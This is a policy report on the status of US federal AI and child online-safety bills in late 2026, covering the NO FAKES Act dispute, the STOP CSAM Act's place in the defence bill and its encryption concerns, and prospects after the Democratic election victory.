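On 29 September, Cruz blocked an attempt to pass the AI Safety Board bill by unanimous consent. He was still working on his own bill about catastrophic risks, which may explain why he didn't want the Senate to settle part of the subject first.

The next day he also objected to Blackburn's NO FAKES Act, the bill on unauthorised AI replicas. According to Raw Story, which relied on a Politico report, Cruz argued that the bill was not ready because of its effect on free speech. He asked whether it could apply to AI-made images and videos like those Trump regularly shares, or to satire from sites such as *The Onion*. "I am happy to work with you," he told Blackburn. "But at least as of now, I object."

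Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was a tool against online scams, which would clearly be illegal offline. Coons, her Democratic co-sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", since it had been through hearings, technical review and committee votes. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee that summer.

Coons had the stronger argument on procedure. A senator can vote to send a bill to the floor and still want changes, but Cruz had had months to ask for them. Blackburn's answer did not fully address Cruz's objection. Scams show why a law is needed, but they are an easier case than a fake video of a politician that is unauthorised but obviously a joke. Congress has to decide how the law should treat such videos. Cruz had supported KOSA even though its opponents raised a similar worry about companies removing lawful posts.

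He also pointed to his own TAKE IT DOWN Act, but that law does not cover the cloned voices that concern Blackburn.

The objection damaged Blackburn's wider package as well as the NO FAKES Act. Cruz had told Trump in July that the package had no realistic path through the Senate, Raw Story reported. In August his committee approved KOSA without preemption, and in September he blocked another main part of the package. The dispute could also hurt Cruz, because Blackburn or any other senator could object if he asked the Senate to pass the CHATBOT Act by unanimous consent.

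### Online safety in the defence bill

Hawley had welcomed House Republicans' failure to put preemption into the 2025 defence bill. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, reports that Hawley announced in July that he had got the STOP CSAM (child sexual abuse material) Act into the Senate version of the 2026 defence bill. The act, which Hawley wrote with the Illinois Democrat Richard Durbin, would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue online services and app stores.

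It was part of a proposed manager's amendment, a bundle of changes that the committee in charge of a bill offers together. The reported attempt included none of the four bills from Cruz's committee.

*The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), published by the anoni.net community, describes the text released in June. Under that text, victims could sue a company for promoting or assisting child sexual exploitation, or for hosting, storing or providing access to abuse material, if it acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness usually means being aware of a substantial risk and ignoring it, which is easier to prove than knowledge. Victims could recover their actual losses or a fixed $300,000, plus lawyers' fees, and a court could add punitive damages. They could sue at any time, and Section 230 would not protect the company.

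KOSA gives families no right to sue, and Cruz's committee had just removed that right from Markey's chatbot bill. The STOP CSAM Act covers a much narrower set of harms, but victims of those harms could sue without waiting for the FTC or a prosecutor to act.

More than 100 organisations that work against child exploitation and trafficking wrote to the leaders of both chambers at the end of October, asking them to keep the bill in the NDAA. They argued that once victims can go to court, "companies that are complicit will finally change their behavior". Durbin had said in October that he welcomed any way of passing the bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He was retiring in January, so if the attempt failed, someone else would have to take over as the bill's leading Democrat.

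On 17 November he and Hawley held a hearing on the dangers children face on the gaming platform Roblox. The day before, the two senators had introduced another bill, to stop companies from forcing cases about children harmed online into arbitration, where a private decision-maker hears the dispute instead of a court. Hawley said that Roblox's terms of use bind victims to arbitration. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported that Durbin urged Congress to pass the defence bill "in the closing days" of the session because protecting children was an important part of it.

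Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told the hearing that a right to sue means little if the case goes to secret arbitration. A 2022 law ended forced arbitration for victims of sexual assault, but according to Gilles, Roblox argues that the law covers only completed physical assaults and does not apply to platforms. Roblox replied that its legal position on arbitration did not reflect its safety record. The company said it requires age checks for chat and blocks images and video there, which may be true but doesn't address Gilles's point about arbitration. Hawley's first bill would achieve much less if companies could keep the resulting cases out of court, and the arbitration bill was not in the manager's amendment that Mollenkamp described.

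A separate deepfake bill, S. 1837, had passed the Senate in January but was stalled in the House. It would let people sue over intimate AI-made images of themselves. On the day of the Roblox hearing, Paris Hilton, the television personality and activist, and other supporters asked the House to take it up.

### Who stood in the way

In July, Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in protest at the administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's version had only come out of the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

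The House version did not include the right to sue, so House and Senate negotiators had to decide whether to add it. An anti-trafficking group's policy director said technology companies were "quite reticent" about any measure on how they handle child exploitation. Civil liberties groups objected more openly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology had signed a letter of concern in June 2025.

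Their main fear was for end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. A company that runs an encrypted app can't search messages for abuse images because it can't read them. The EFF thinks a court could still find the company reckless if an offender sent such images through the app and a victim sued. It also thinks companies would weaken their encryption to avoid that risk.

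The June text partly answers this. A court could not hold a company liable solely because it uses encryption, lacks the means to decrypt messages, or declines to weaken its system. A company sued by a victim for hosting the images would also have a defence if it could not remove them without compromising encryption. The EFF's reading of the recklessness standard also draws on an earlier version of the bill.

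The defence's weak point is timing, because the company would have to prove it at trial, after paying for most of a lawsuit. The victim could also use the encryption as evidence of the company's motive or intent, if the rules of evidence allow it, alongside other complaints, such as ignored reports from users. A large company can afford to fight such a case, but a small messaging service might change its product to avoid one. If it uses the same design everywhere, people outside the United States would lose protection too. Letting judges decide the encryption defence early in a case would answer much of the objection.

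Mullin also opposed using the defence bill at all, because doing so would sharply limit debate and amendments. He noted that knowingly possessing or distributing abuse material is already a serious crime, and that platforms already break the law if they know about it and do nothing. Supporters could reply that those laws leave victims dependent on prosecutors, and that the ordinary legislative process had not worked.

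### The position on 5 December 2026

The negotiators had not published the final text of the NDAA by 5 December, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption*. On 4 December, Mullin wrote that Congress would probably vote on it in the week of 7 December. It was therefore still unknown whether the STOP CSAM Act had survived the negotiations.

The main bills had got this far:

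| Bill | Furthest point reached | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| KOSA, CHATBOT Act, Youth AI Privacy Act and AI toy bill | Senate Commerce Committee approved them on 5 August | Vote in the full Senate |
| SCREEN Act | Won a majority in the same committee, but not a valid vote | Second committee vote |
| GUARD Act | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 30 April | Vote in the full Senate |
| KIDS Act | House passed it on 29 June | Vote in the Senate |
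| COPPA 2.0 | Each chamber passed its own version | Agreement on one text |
| NO FAKES Act | Reached the Senate floor, where Cruz objected | Another attempt in the Senate |
| STOP CSAM Act | In a proposed amendment to the Senate's defence bill | A place in the final NDAA |
| S. 1837, on intimate deepfakes | Senate passed it in January | Vote in the House |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July | Committee action |

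Any bill that has not become law lapses when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Even a bill that one chamber has passed must then be reintroduced and passed again. KOSA lapsed this way at the end of 2022 and again at the end of 2024.

### What the Democratic victory changes

Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee and control over its markups in January. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, would normally take over. Cruz's Senate term runs until 2031, so he will still be able to object to bills on the floor.

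A Democratic majority could make a large difference to details that the committee settled on party lines. It would probably keep the 30-day limit on a chatbot's memory of a child, which Republicans voted to remove in August. It might also restore parents' right to sue under Markey's bill, which the committee removed under Republican control. The SCREEN Act would have much worse prospects, since every Democrat on the committee voted against it.

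The House could change more. Republican leaders there have resisted KOSA's duty of care, but Pallone, who is next in line to chair Guthrie's committee, wanted one in the June compromise. His chairmanship would improve KOSA's chances considerably. It would be less good for the CHATBOT Act, because he has also warned about the access parental controls can give abusive parents.

Democrats will still need Republican votes to end debate on a bill in the Senate. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans. KOSA already had far more Republican support than that, but a new AI bill might not.

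Trump's signature is the larger obstacle. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member voted, that would require 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members, by Hashim's figures. The White House had signalled support for KOSA's duty of care in June, but as part of a deal that included preemption, and Trump could ask for preemption again as a condition of signing. But he might find a popular child-safety bill hard to refuse.

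Hashim expected the defeat to make Trump more willing to sign strong AI laws. He predicted that in the first few months of 2027 Congress would pass mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models, with narrower preemption than in the FRONTIER Act. The new majorities give some support to his prediction about Congress. His prediction about Trump is mostly a guess about how Trump reacts to losing, and Hashim conceded that nothing about him was certain. The legal scholars Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) were more cautious in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, where they thought the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

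### What the Democrats might do for children

The new majority had no agreed plan for AI. One party insider told Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) that "there is no plan", only "various tribes warring in the dark". Their paper, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, described several camps. One would begin with policies most people accept, such as limits on addictive features aimed at children. Others gave priority to worker protection, data centres or independent audits of advanced models.

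Trahan set out her own priorities on 1 December in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), starting with catastrophic risk. Her updated FRONTIER Act would put independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, require developers to report near misses, and let the government pause a model whose developer had failed to deal with a catastrophic risk. Trahan called the version she had introduced with Obernolte in July "table stakes", the minimum a serious proposal must now contain. Like the September draft in the Senate, her update would let the government stop a model.

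A law on advanced models could help or delay the children's bills. Both parties could use it to settle the argument over preemption, and KOSA could then pass separately. But the same committees would need time for both, and in August they had already postponed one subject to work on the other.

Most Democrats support KOSA, which covers social media, but they are less united on chatbots. Blumenthal is a sponsor of the GUARD Act, Schatz and Schiff are sponsors of the CHATBOT Act, and Markey has a bill of his own. Much of this could go into a single law, but Congress would have to decide whether a parent may allow a 15-year-old to use a companion chatbot, which the CHATBOT Act permits and the GUARD Act prohibits.
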